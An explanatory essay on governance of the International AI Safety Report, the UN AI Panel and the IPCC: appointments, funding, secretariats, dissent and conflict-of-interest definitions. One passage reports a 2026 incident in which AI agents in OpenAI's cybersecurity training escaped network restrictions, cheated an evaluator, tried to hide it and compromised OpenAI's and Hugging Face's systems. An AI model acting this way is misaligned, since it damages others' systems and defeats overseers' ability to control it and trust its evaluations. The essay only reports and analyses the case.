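# Independence, declared interests and open sources in government-commissioned reviews of AI risk

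## Who commissions reviews of AI risk and what the reviews promise

A commissioned review is an assessment of evidence that one or more governments ask outside experts to write. Two such reviews matter most for AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and has had two full editions. The UN Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and published its first report in July 2026. Both summarise existing research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong, without recommending policy. They are comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

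Other kinds of document also assess AI risk. A company's risk report covers its own models. Staff write it with access that outsiders lack, and the company decides what to publish. An auditor may also get inside access, but examines one company or system against a set standard and reaches a verdict. State analysts write intelligence assessments for officials using secret sources, so the public seldom sees them. A commissioned review covers a much wider field than an audit, usually with much less access. It draws mostly on what others have published, including the companies' own reports, and is itself published.

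Reviews of AI risk depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Hardly anyone in a ministry or a parliament can rerun a test of whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, and often nobody outside the company can. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which came out of an expert workshop in July 2024, pointed out that much of the newest data on frontier AI is proprietary, and that competition and legal worries could influence what companies choose to share. Readers who cannot check the evidence have to decide how far to trust the people who selected and weighed it, so they need to know who those people are, who asked them, what they stand to gain and which sources they used. This information doesn't settle whether a particular finding is true, since authors can be right or wrong whether or not they have ties to an AI company,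 but it helps readers see where to look more closely.

### The International AI Safety Report

According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair the writing, and he has chaired every edition since.

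The interim version of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out on 17 May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, ahead of one in India. A yearly report was too slow for the field, so the team added shorter "Key Updates" on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

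All the editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio gives two reasons in the foreword: careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and the UN Panel was going to cover the broader concerns.

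The 2026 contributor list shows how the work divides:

- **Writers.** Under the chair there are two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most of them work at universities, research institutes and think tanks.
- **Government nominees.** An Expert Advisory Panel, with members whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated, gives technical feedback on the draft.
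- **Senior advisers.** These are 24 researchers and policy experts, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.
- **Outside reviewers.** Civil society groups and 18 companies comment on the same draft. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products are among those under assessment.
- **Secretariat.** Nine people at the UK's AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, run the process.

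Under rules that the UK government published in February 2024, the chair decides the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. If the government nominees cannot agree on a point, the chair decides, and those who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Pouget and colleagues recount that Ireland's nominee used that right in the interim report to record a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". Besides commenting, the nominees will share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, which lists the members.

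At the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a full report typically takes five to seven years. No government has a veto of that kind over the International AI Safety Report, which is a large part of why it can appear every year.

The 2026 report describes the final say in more collective terms than the 2024 rules do. It states that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content". The disclaimer still gives the chair ultimate responsibility, and adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. A reader can therefore hold the chair responsible for the whole report, but cannot assume that the chair or any other contributor would defend every sentence.

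Officials have sometimes claimed more independence than the published process supports. On the web page for the first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), they wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". In the next sentence they credited civil society and industry leaders around the world with valuable input, and then added that the chair and writers had included feedback where needed. Because input that changes a text is influence, they could accurately have claimed only that companies and governments could comment but could not force a change.

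### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Panel to produce one annual report that is "policy-relevant" but "non-prescriptive", and allows thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit. Military AI is outside the Panel's remit. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.

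More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for candidates that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed the candidates. The same three bodies now staff the Panel's secretariat. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected, and the Inquirer reported the Trump administration's concern about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them.

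On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, so Bengio helps to lead both reviews. Two more of the Panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The overlap is small for a panel of 40, but it includes the most senior post in each body, so agreement between the two reviews is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

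The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that the Panel exists to inform. The Panel prepared the report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. According to its disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and members need not endorse every point, but the disclaimer does not identify who disagreed with what. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

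The UN's choice of design is debatable. In 2024, before the Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues advised the UN to copy the IPCC by involving member states in the drafting, and to leave the quick technical assessment of advanced AI to a separate body of independent scientists. They worried that a purely scientist-led UN review might weaken the treatment of risk and still fail to persuade governments. (Two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.) The General Assembly instead chose a Panel whose members were appointed by states but whose findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This protects the text from bargaining between governments, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings.

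*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows why authorship matters. Published in September 2026, it covers an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief's web page lists its evidence as disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. Almost no reader of the brief could independently check what those sources report.

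Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, did not dispute that the breach happened, but objected to the choice of case and the framing. They thought the Panel had treated a failure of secure engineering and corporate oversight as a fault in the model, and had played down legal liability as a remedy. They also complained of the Panel's "structural opacity". Their criticism of the framing is fair about emphasis, but it goes too far if it means that the Panel ignored the company's part. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first gives the "immediate lesson" that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It then raises the "more insidious and grave concern" that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals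 of their own. More data from the incident might not settle which of these deserves the headline. The Panel had to choose, so readers will reasonably want to know its members' backgrounds and ties.

### The principles of February 2024

The UK government set out the International AI Safety Report's obligations to its readers before any of the report was published. The government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), dated 1 February 2024, consists of 33 numbered paragraphs of "principles and procedures". In its press release, the government said that best practice at initiatives such as the IPCC had inspired them. Pouget and colleagues wrote that the UK had set the procedures "unilaterally", but on the page for the 2025 edition the government described them as agreed by the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel. Both accounts could be true if the nominees later accepted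 what the government had drafted, but the page gives no date for the agreement.

Nine of the paragraphs are principles. Several are expected of any scientific assessment: a breadth of views among the experts, impartial treatment of the evidence, a clear statement of where experts agree and disagree, and no policy recommendations. Three of the principles directly concern trust.

Principle 7 calls for reports that are "transparent about the sources used and the interests of those contributing to outputs". An interest is any tie, such as money, a job, a role or a relationship, that could give a contributor a stake in a review's findings. Contributors usually disclose these ties in a declaration of interests, a written statement that the body collecting it may publish or keep confidential. Principle 7 does not mention declarations. It also sets no threshold for what counts as an interest and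 does not specify whether naming a contributor's employer would be enough.

The UK's principle calls for transparency but sets out no procedure, whereas the General Assembly did set one out for the UN Panel. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so after appointment. (A conflict of interest is an interest that could significantly impair a contributor's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage.) The General Assembly wanted donors' contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency", but it did not say the same of members' disclosures.

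Principle 9 allows sources that no journal has peer-reviewed, provided that they are "high-quality", on the grounds that the field is "developing at pace". This grey literature includes company reports, preprints and think-tank papers. The concession is hard to avoid, since researchers often publish important AI work outside journals to get it out quickly, but the document doesn't define "high-quality". Principle 10 helps a little, because under it authors should acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite, where relevant.

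Under principle 3, the authors should follow an open process that the public knows about, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". Classified material is information that a state restricts by law to people with security clearance. The exception applies to openness about the process, and principle 7 has no matching exception for sources or interests, which leaves open how the two principles fit together. The exception may have had little effect on the evidence in the first round, because Pouget and colleagues found that the interim report used only published sources and had no mechanism for including classified or proprietary data.

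Paragraph 14 of the government's document requires the principles and procedures to be reviewed and updated before any further reports. Paragraph 15 limits the organisational rules, including the chair's final say, to the two versions of the first report, which became the interim report of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025. The 2026 edition is clearly a further report, so a revision was due before it.

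The UK government's site shows no public sign of a revision to the February 2024 document that sets out the principles and organisational rules. As of October 2025, the change log of the web page that carries it, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), had two entries, one for first publication and one for a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. The government has since sent readers to the report's own website for future editions, and a revised text may exist there or among the panel's papers. The 2026 edition has a one-page account of its scope, independence and process, which covers who writes, who reviews and who has discretion over the text, but not contributors' interests. The nine principles, unlike the organisational rules, have no expiry date and refer to "reports" in general, so the February 2024 wording on interests is still the promise against which to judge the series.

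## Independence from governments, companies and funders

The UN Panel has "independent" in its full name, and the countries at Bletchley asked for an "independent" report. The word means little unless it is clear whom a review is independent of, and in which decisions. A review's writers can choose their wording without influence from AI companies and still depend on one government for their staff and budget. It is more useful to ask which outsider could have changed each decision.

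Six questions cover most of what matters, and public documents usually answer them:

- Who appoints the experts?
- Who pays?
- Who runs the secretariat, the office that organises the work and handles the drafts?
- Who sets the scope?
- Who has the last word on the text?
- Who owns the copyright?

The answers show who had the means to influence a review, but it is much harder to check from outside whether anyone used them.

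The table gives the answers for the two AI reviews and the IPCC, but omits copyright. Most of the IPCC column draws on *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025).

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | The UK government commissioned the chair, who picks the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments nominate authors and the IPCC's Bureau selects them |
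| Money | The UK government provides the secretariat and operational support | Three governments and a private fund | Mostly voluntary contributions |
| Secretariat | The UK's AI Security Institute, with Mila | Staff of three UN bodies | UN agencies provide support |
| Scope | The chair | The General Assembly sets the remit and the members pick topics within it | Governments help to define the questions |
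| Last word on the text | The chair | The 40 members | Governments for the summary, authors for the full report |

### One government as host

In the foreword to the UK government's interim report of May 2024, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to give the writers "complete independence". As written, the rules of February 2024 support this, since they give no minister or official a say over the final text.

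Officials have a larger role before the text is final. Under the UK government's rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers, collates the government nominees' comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises on "making the report suitable for a policy audience". This is normal work for a secretariat, but it means that staff at one government's institute see the other governments' objections and help turn them into edits. In 2024 the same institute also gave its own feedback on the interim report, and the secretariat thanked it in the acknowledgements alongside outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

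The UK government described the arrangement as temporary, writing on its page for the 2025 edition that it would keep the secretariat until there was agreement on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later the secretariat was still at the AI Security Institute, with a smaller group at Mila, the chair's institute.

Copyright has mattered little. The Crown owns the copyright in the 2026 edition, but the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy, adapt and republish the text, so the UK could not use its ownership to withdraw a finding from circulation. Requests to reproduce material from the report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI go to the UN, according to the panel's publication page.

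Companies have become more involved in the report since its first version. For the interim report, Bengio "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". In the same note, he acknowledged that companies had driven most of the recent advances and had done research on risk that the report cited. He invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. By 2026, 18 companies were commenting on the draft.

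Despite the exclusion in 2024, at least one person from a large technology company could read the full draft. Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members gave feedback on that draft.

Letting companies comment is defensible, because they know things about their own models that nobody else does, and commenting doesn't give them a veto. But in the acknowledgements to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name the companies without saying what each one asked for or what the writers changed in response. Readers would need that information to judge the companies' influence.

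### Dissent on the record

The only formal remedy for government nominees who lose an argument over the International AI Safety Report has been the right to have their view noted. The interim report notes such views in a section called "Differing views", where the first two entries are from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. He objected that the report's tone was excessively negative. He worried that readers would think the outlook bleak "no matter what steps are taken", and that the report would then have less effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to assess what generative AI does to the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover the range of regulatory approaches as well as technical fixes.

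Both entries are about tone and scope, and neither contests a finding. Tone and scope are where a chair has the most discretion and where outsiders will find it hardest to tell a scientific judgement from a preference. The procedure did some good, because readers would not otherwise have known that a government's nominee thought the framing was off.

The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no section for dissenting views, though a footnote could still record dissent. The UK wrote the procedure for recording dissent only for the two versions of the first report, so a lack of recorded dissent in 2026 is weak evidence that the nominees agreed.

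### The missing United States

The UK government's list of 4 July 2025 includes Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, as the US government's nominee. The 2026 edition lists the same nominating countries except the United States, which reduces the number from 30 to 29.

When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. The reason is unclear, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. US officials may have disliked something in the text, or the administration may have been pulling back from international commitments generally, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

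The general retreat seems the likelier explanation, because the US opposed the UN Panel in the same month, before the Panel had written anything. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to two, with only the US and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The US called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That objection can't explain why the US is absent from the International AI Safety Report, which the UN doesn't run, so the US may still have objected to the report's content.

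A government can refuse to endorse a review and still engage with it. The US took part at working level when the Panel presented its report in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The US speaker, a White House science adviser, talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

The episode is also the hardest test so far of the International AI Safety Report's independence from governments. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, withheld its support, and the report still came out ahead of the summit in India. If the writers had needed every government's approval, they might have had to bargain with Washington over the text or publish nothing. The drawback is that American officials can more easily disown the report.

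### Donors and secretariat at the UN Panel

Governments argued hard over how much influence they should have on the UN Panel's work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement on keeping big technology companies at a distance, but Oweke doubts this is achievable when four of the 40 members work mainly for such firms.

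States could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague" resolution, which included no process for setting the UN Panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. The UN Panel's members had to work out much of their procedure themselves, partly at a retreat in Madrid in April 2026, less than three months before their report was due.

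*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised the report a week after it came out. The Panel names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It doesn't give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. The critics, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, add that "this is not evidence of capture", which is right. But the General Assembly had asked for donors' contributions to be public, and a list of names barely meets that request, because readers can't tell whether a donor paid for one meeting or most of the budget.

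(The critics disclosed ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and the outlet that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network.)

Voluntary funding also puts the members in an awkward position. At the United Nations' *briefing on the Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), held on 19 June, Bengio told the General Assembly that more retreats like the one in Madrid would be vital, and asked the governments about to receive his report to keep funding them.

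Tucker and colleagues prefer pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody can match one government's money to one output. One precedent is the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the UN's regular budget has supported since the 1950s. Velasco and colleagues credit the committee's long stability partly to this funding, and they warn that the IPCC's dependence on voluntary donors may influence its priorities or timelines. Regular funding would still leave the Panel dependent on governments, because the General Assembly votes on that budget. The Panel would rely on all states, including those that voted against it, instead of a few friendly donors. This is probably the better arrangement, because cutting off a review in an open vote is harder than quietly not renewing a grant.

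Where to house the secretariat was contentious from the start. Tucker and colleagues object that it sits within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between that office and the scientific work. States had anticipated this problem. Oweke recalls in his Council on Foreign Relations article that they were unwilling to give the job to that office and wanted to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI. They knew that those bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that some give self-serving advice.

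The outcome looks like a compromise, since the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO also supply staff. But the office had already helped to screen the candidates. Its head, Amandeep Gill, was listed in July 2025 as the UN's nominee on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, so one UN office has been involved in both reviews.

### How the UN Panel settles its agenda and its text

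Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether the UN Panel sets its own agenda or faces the kind of government filtering that the IPCC does. Bengio had answered much of this in June, when he told the General Assembly that the members as a whole chose the themes of their seven working groups and that everyone had access to every group's drafts and meetings. States pressed for their own priorities in public. India wanted as much attention to opportunities as to risks, and the European Union listed topics for thematic briefs. Ressa mentioned several topics that the members had discussed, including the environment and child safety. The topic of the Panel's first brief, AI agents and the loss of human control, was on neither list, unless it falls under the EU's broad "recent developments in AI". This is modest evidence that the members decide for themselves.

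The critics' better argument is that the Panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, yet the report presents a smoothed consensus. At the United Nations briefing, Bengio explained that the members had prepared for dissent by having each member read the finished text and either sign off or refuse. No member refused. The report would have noted any refusal at the end, but a refusal could not have blocked publication.

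This protects the majority from a veto, but it records disagreement crudely. A member who objects to one finding and accepts the other fifty must either reject the report or keep quiet. Ressa told the delegates that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Notes on individual findings, which the 2024 rules of the International AI Safety Report allowed government nominees to add, would serve readers better.

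The EU also asked how the Panel handles conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies. Ressa listed several safeguards: continuing disclosure by members, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. These measures should make it harder for an employer or a ministry to pressure a member during drafting, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check for such pressure.

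Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation and its responses to expert feedback. This openness would let outsiders check the Panel's work, but it conflicts with the privacy that shields members. Summaries that record the arguments without naming the speakers would give up little of that protection.

### Line-by-line approval and home governments at the IPCC

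The IPCC's full reports often run to more than 1,000 pages, so most officials are likely to read the short summary, which governments approve line by line. Governments also send the authors comments on the draft before the approval session.

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined whether IPCC authors favour comments from their home governments. These comments are unusually well documented, and the study used all 4,954 that governments made on the draft summary of the 2022 report on cutting emissions. Research assistants compared the draft before and after revision and recorded, for each comment, whether the IPCC authors had incorporated its point and whether they had deleted anything.

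Each passage of the summary refers to chapters of the full report, so Crippa and Bayer could identify which authors were responsible for it and count how many worked in the commenting government's country. They excluded purely editorial comments, comments from the EU, and comments that made several points or covered several passages, which left 3,646 comments.

In one comment, India asked the authors to delete the word "potential" from a passage, and they did. The United States asked why solar and onshore wind had different shares of electricity production despite having about the same installed capacity, and the authors rewrote a caption to explain it. Saudi Arabia asked them to rewrite a sentence on projected warming because it found the language policy-prescriptive, but they left the sentence unchanged. An accepted comment can therefore be a political edit or a good question, and the coding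 does not distinguish between them.

The authors accepted 31% of comments on average and deleted text in response to 8%. Countries with many authors tended to do better. The authors accepted 37% of comments from both the United States and Germany, and deleted text in response to 12% and 10% respectively. Across countries, though, the share of authors correlated only weakly with the rate of success, at 0.27 for changes and 0.28 for deletions, and neither correlation was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Belgium and St Lucia did well with few or no authors.

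In their main analysis, which looks at individual comments, Crippa and Bayer found that authors were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked. They call the finding correlational. Countries with large research communities may also send better-informed comments, and the country averages alone can't rule that out.

Direct pressure doesn't seem to be the cause, because authors who worked for governments showed no sign of favouring their own government. Crippa and Bayer think careers explain it, since accepting a home government's comment can help an academic win appointments or steer public money towards their field. In their survey of 225 IPCC authors, 26% gave future academic or political appointments as a motive for taking part, 27% gave the prospect of shaping research funding, and two thirds thought that IPCC reports directly affect national research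 priorities.

In an experiment in the same survey, however, Crippa and Bayer found no favouritism when they showed authors government comments and varied the government's nationality at random. They suggest that respondents behaved differently because each made decisions alone, whereas real IPCC authors decide in teams and can appeal to the full report. This explanation came after the result, but it implies that authors who must personally justify each decision may show less favouritism. If the home government can see an author's choices, though, the author could also use them to signal loyalty.

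Removing the government veto would not remove this kind of tie, because the experts who write the International AI Safety Report and those who sit on the UN Panel also have home governments with research budgets and posts to fill. Outsiders could run the same test on the AI reviews if they had the comments, the drafts before and after, and a record of who handled which passage.

### Does government approval buy acceptance?

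The argument for letting governments approve a text is that they will then find it harder to disown. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC's line-by-line approval with securing political buy-in from all 195 member governments, and note that IPCC assessments became the scientific basis of the Paris Agreement.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended barring experts with current ties to industry or government from the panel's main committee. A council of 40 states would review the committee's annual report and could change the wording by a two-thirds majority, while any single state could add a dissenting footnote. They argued that some indirect political influence makes governments more likely to find the work relevant and use it. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

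Velasco and colleagues list three drawbacks of government involvement: delay, political bargaining over scientific summaries, and the risk that governments soften or play up particular findings. Only 10% of the IPCC authors surveyed by Crippa and Bayer regarded the panel's summaries as purely scientific.

Government approval also seems to achieve less than its supporters hope. The United States sent 540 comments on the 2022 summary, more than any other country, and took part in a process that requires every government's assent, but it still left the Paris Agreement. A government that has approved a text may find it awkward to dispute its facts, but its successor need not feel bound, and neither has to act on those facts. The reviews of AI risk have drawn broad support without government approval. Of the 30 countries on the International AI Safety Report's list in July 2025, 29 remained on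 it in 2026.

Speed is probably the deciding factor for AI, because an IPCC cycle can take seven years, and by then a summary of what AI systems can do would be badly out of date. The two-thirds rule of Morse and colleagues would be much quicker, but it would still let a coalition of governments rewrite a finding that embarrassed them or their companies. Signed dissent achieves part of the same purpose with far fewer drawbacks. A government can record its objection next to the finding in the report, and the experts keep control of the wording.

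## What counts as a conflict of interest

Leaving the wording to experts makes their own ties more important, and people who argue about those ties often confuse four ideas. Suppose a researcher helping to write a review owns shares in an AI company. The shares are an interest. They become a conflict of interest when, for instance, she drafts the passage on whether the company's safeguards work, because her stake could impair her objectivity. If she has sold the shares but an old web page still lists her as an investor, there is only the appearance of a conflict. Bias is a strongly held view that may shape her judgement, such as a conviction that the company exaggerates its safety work, and she can have it without owning any shares.

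The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Selling her shares ends the conflict but doesn't change her conviction. A colleague with the opposite conviction can balance that, but one with shares in a rival AI company doesn't offset her shareholding, because both might gain if the review played down the risks.

### The IPCC's definition, clause by clause

Unlike the UK's principles, the IPCC's (2011) conflict of interest policy, since amended three times, defines its terms in paragraphs 11 to 17.

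Paragraph 11 defines a conflict of interest as "any current professional, financial or other interest" that could significantly impair someone's objectivity in their IPCC work or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. Because of the word "could", nobody has to show that the interest changed anything. The advantage need not go to the author. The paragraph also treats circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question an author's objectivity as a potential conflict. The author must disclose these circumstances, but they do not by themselves exclude anyone.

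Paragraph 12 distinguishes conflict of interest from bias, which it treats as normal. Author teams should include people with different perspectives, and those who select them should balance the biases. The paragraph describes a conflict more narrowly, as arising when someone "could secure a direct and material gain" from an IPCC report's findings. A person does not have a conflict merely because they hold a view they believe is correct and do not personally stand to gain from.

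These two paragraphs are hard to reconcile. An author whose employer would gain an unfair advantage has a conflict under paragraph 11, but perhaps not under paragraph 12, which requires the author to gain personally. The guidance attached to the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* joins the two tests with "and", which supports the narrow reading, but it also requires authors to disclose anything that might make a reasonable person doubt them. In practice, authors have to disclose widely, and the people who judge the disclosures have discretion over what counts as a conflict.

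The remaining paragraphs set limits:

- Paragraph 13 rules out any assessment of an author's character or ability to stay objective despite a conflict. This spares the IPCC a judgement that it could hardly make, and means that a finding of conflict is no accusation.
- Paragraph 14 restricts the policy to current interests. A pending job application counts, but the mere possibility of applying one day does not.
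- Paragraphs 15 and 16 require disclosure only of "significant and relevant" interests. Examples include jobs, consulting, investments, patents, private research funding, and seats on the boards of non-profit or advocacy groups.
- Paragraph 17 tells authors to avoid approving, on a government's behalf, text that they helped to write. It matters little for the AI reviews, whose text no government approves.

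### How the US National Academies define it

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, once used almost the same definition. *NAS on COI* (Pielke, 2010) quotes a version that also refers to impaired objectivity and an unfair "competitive" advantage, and the IPCC probably borrowed from it.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) lists what counts as a conflict for members of committees that write reports. A member has a conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect a financial interest of the member, a spouse or partner, or a dependent child. A member also has a conflict if they currently have a job, paid advisory role, expert witness role, board seat or certain research funding with an organisation that has such an interest. A conflict disqualifies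 the member unless the Academies cannot find anyone else suitable. Weaker ties don't disqualify a member, but the Academies must disclose them when the committee forms and again in its report.

| | IPCC | National Academies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | The interest could impair objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage | The work could directly and predictably affect a financial interest |
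| Past ties | Outside the policy once they have fully expired | Members disclose those of the last five years |
| Future jobs | A pending application counts | Not on the list |
| Shares | No minimum, but broadly diversified funds are exempt | Holdings under $15,000 and diversified funds are exempt |
| Strong views | The team should balance them | The committee should balance them, and nobody closed to new evidence may serve |

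A list is easier to apply, because two officials who read the same form will usually reach the same answer. But it misses whatever its drafters did not think of. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a Washington watchdog group, called the definition the Academies then used too narrow and complained of "potentially gaping loopholes". Taylor reports in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that an earlier revision of the policy followed revelations that committee members had not disclosed ties to industry.

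The current policy partly addresses this criticism by requiring members to disclose a wide range of information, including publications from the last five years that take a position on a central issue. Readers therefore learn something about members' biases as well as their finances. For AI reviews, the Academies' list seems better for deciding what to publish, and the IPCC's broader test seems better for catching unusual cases.

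### Do interests shift findings?

Medicine has the best evidence, because reports of drug trials usually declare who paid, and trials within a field are often similar enough to compare. The largest synthesis is a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews. It covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about 1.3 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results, and the ratio was about the same for favourable conclusions. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 78 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

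*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in newer data. Among the most cited trials from those years that had industry funding, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. Some of this gap may be innocent, because companies choose which drugs to take to trial, and a company that chooses well will get more good results without distorting any of them.

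Research on statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, hints at where industry funding influences a study. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found larger benefits in studies that industry had not funded. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded papers drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference just small enough that it could be due to chance. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored study of whether statins are worth their cost reached a favourable conclusion. Such studies involve many modelling choices, so researchers have more discretion than they would when measuring arteries.

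If interests affect interpretation more than measurement, commissioned reviews are quite vulnerable to bias, because reviewers mostly interpret other people's measurements. But the medical studies compare research by who funded it, not by reviewers' ties, and an effect of 1.3 across thousands of trials is very weak evidence about any one author.

Conflicts of interest could plausibly affect AI evaluations too, though how much is uncertain. Outside evaluators typically test a frontier model because the developer has agreed to it or has commissioned and paid for the work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that payment can create a conflict of interest and that even unpaid evaluators may face limits on what they report. Some of them work for evaluation organisations, so they have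 an interest in how this market develops. Repeating the medical comparison in AI would require authors to declare their ties about as consistently as drug researchers do.

### Hard cases in AI

**Shares in an AI company.** Both policies cover shares, but the Academies' policy uses the phrase "directly and predictably". A shareholder could argue that a review without policy recommendations affects a company's value only indirectly, since governments, customers or investors would have to act on it first. The IPCC's reasonable-person test works better here because most people would question a shareholder's objectivity about the company's safety.

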